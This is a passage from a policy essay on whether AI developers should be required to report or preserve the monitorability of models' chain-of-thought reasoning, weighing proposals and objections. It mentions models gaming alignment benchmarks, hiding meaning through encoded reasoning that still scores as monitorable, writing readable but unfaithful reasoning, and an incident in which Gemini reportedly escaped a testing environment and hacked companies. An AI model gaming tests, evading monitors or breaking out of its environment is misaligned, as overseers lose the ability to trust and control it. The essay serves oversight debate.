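Davies and Bearman scored, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well an outsider could verify each indicator without trusting the developer. Access to the raw reasoning got a 5, the legibility and faithfulness tests each got a 4, architecture and detection each got a 3, and uplift got a 2. Uplift, where outsiders have to trust the developer most, is also the only indicator for which all three companies got full marks in the audit.

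An evaluator with raw access could rerun most of the tests, and others can check some of the figures. Researchers outside OpenAI, for example, have already estimated what Astra can do without a chain of thought. A developer can make a better estimate because it can first train the model on similar tasks. Redwood wants figures from such thorough testing, since a quick test may understate a model's abilities.

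A developer could also train its models to do well on the published tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Davies and Bearman hope that using several indicators will expose this. For example, a company's faithfulness scores might improve while its monitor kept missing harmful behaviour. A company that trained on every type of test might avoid this mismatch, so evaluators should keep some tests secret or write new ones for each review.

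In a comment under *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases*, Schulz argues that the metrics discussed there can't detect encoded reasoning, so a model could hide its meaning and still score as monitorable. Davies and Bearman's rewording tests are meant for this case. Schulz also argues that a low score doesn't necessarily make monitoring useless. A model might score badly because it left an important consideration out of a medical answer, yet still have to reason readably before it could cause a catastrophe. A law that blocked models below a fixed average score could block that model and allow a more dangerous one.

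### Whether a bad result changes anything

Disclosure is meant to deter developers from letting monitorability decline. Davies and Bearman add that it would show companies willing to make sacrifices for monitorability whether their competitors were doing the same. Astra is the best test so far of the deterrent effect, and the result is discouraging, since OpenAI released the model despite its own unfavorable report.

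One case can't show that publicity never works. OpenAI published the results in the system card for the release, so most of the criticism came too late to affect that release, though it may affect the next one. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and published research on the causes of the decline, but it might have done both without the criticism. A better test would be a report that reached an evaluator or regulator some weeks before release, while the company could still change its plans.

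Davies and Bearman accept that a developer could publish falling scores and do nothing about them. They value the reports partly as evidence for stronger measures, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend. Much of the debate in September depended on OpenAI's figures.

The reports should be fairly cheap to produce, since developers already run many of the tests and publish system cards. Davies and Bearman would have companies report more without restricting what they build. Redwood's reviews would cost more because outside experts would need staff time and computing power. The experts would also need access to confidential results. Details of the architecture are the most sensitive information. Redwood concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but considers the public interest strong enough to justify it.

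Mandatory reports are much easier to justify than mandatory limits that keep models readable. Replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer takes extra computing power, and if a rule also restricted design, developers would lose any gains they might have made from looping or latent reasoning.

### The case against a binding requirement

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI can't become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They were writing after incidents involving several companies' agents, including one in which Google's Gemini broke out of a third-party testing environment and hacked multiple companies. Leaving transparency to the developers involved looks hard to justify after such incidents, but there are serious arguments against making it compulsory.

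A law requiring readable reasoning could lock in one kind of architecture, because laws are slow to change. The chain of thought became useful for oversight because of how transformers happened to develop, and nobody chose it as the best way to inspect an AI system. A future design might write out no reasoning but have activations that overseers can read more reliably than any text. A law passed in 2027 might make that design illegal.

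The best reply is to regulate the result. Shah and Dragan's rule would allow a new design if its developer could show that monitoring hadn't gotten worse, and Schulz's safety case lets the developer choose any design that passes. Davies and Bearman also accept that preserving the chain of thought should become a lower priority if monitoring actions alone becomes good enough. But all of these approaches need trustworthy tests. Cotra thinks that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her objection is strong against fixed limits but much weaker against compulsory reporting, which would produce some of the evidence needed for better tests.

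A requirement might also reward text that is readable but unfaithful. If a company can't sell a model until its reasoning scores well, it has a strong incentive to train for the score. The model could learn to write clear, sensible reasoning that has little to do with what it computes, and regulators would be more confident with less reason to be. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chain-of-thought is already neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. OpenAI's experiment with penalising suspicious thoughts shows how training could make reasoning less faithful.

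This problem is most serious for a rule based on legibility alone. A developer that made its model's reasoning tidier but less honest should do worse on tests of whether a monitor catches known misbehaviour. Under Li and colleagues' standard for reporting claims, the developer also could not present legibility as proof of faithfulness. A binding rule should probably also require developers to disclose any training pressure on the chain of thought and give evaluators access to the training records, since outsiders have no other way to check.

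Foreign developers could also undermine a national restriction. Davies and Bearman focus on American developers when they discuss coordination. If the United States restricted opaque designs and China didn't, Chinese companies could use them to sell cheaper or more capable models and take customers from the companies that obeyed. The world would then rely more on models that nobody can monitor, which the law was meant to prevent.

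For now, the leading Chinese developers are in some ways more transparent. DeepSeek and Moonshot return their models' raw reasoning, and Redwood could calculate the depth of their models because the weights are public. The EU's rules also cover foreign companies that put models on the EU market. A Chinese developer could still switch to latent reasoning next year. The objection is therefore weak against disclosure requirements, which would lose a company few customers, but strong against strict design limits without an international agreement.

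Finally, a requirement could distract developers from making models behave well, which surely matters more to most users than clear explanations. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but OpenAI's tests suggest that it behaves better. A regulator that had blocked Astra for being harder to monitor would have left people using the model that behaved worse.

People can know that a model behaves well only if they can check. Some of the evidence in Astra's favour comes from monitors, and Astra is harder for them to read. AISI points out that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, so overseers need to track what agents do and be able to work out afterwards what went wrong. Reading the reasoning also helps developers improve a model's behaviour, because it can reveal a motive that training should address, as the July transcripts did.
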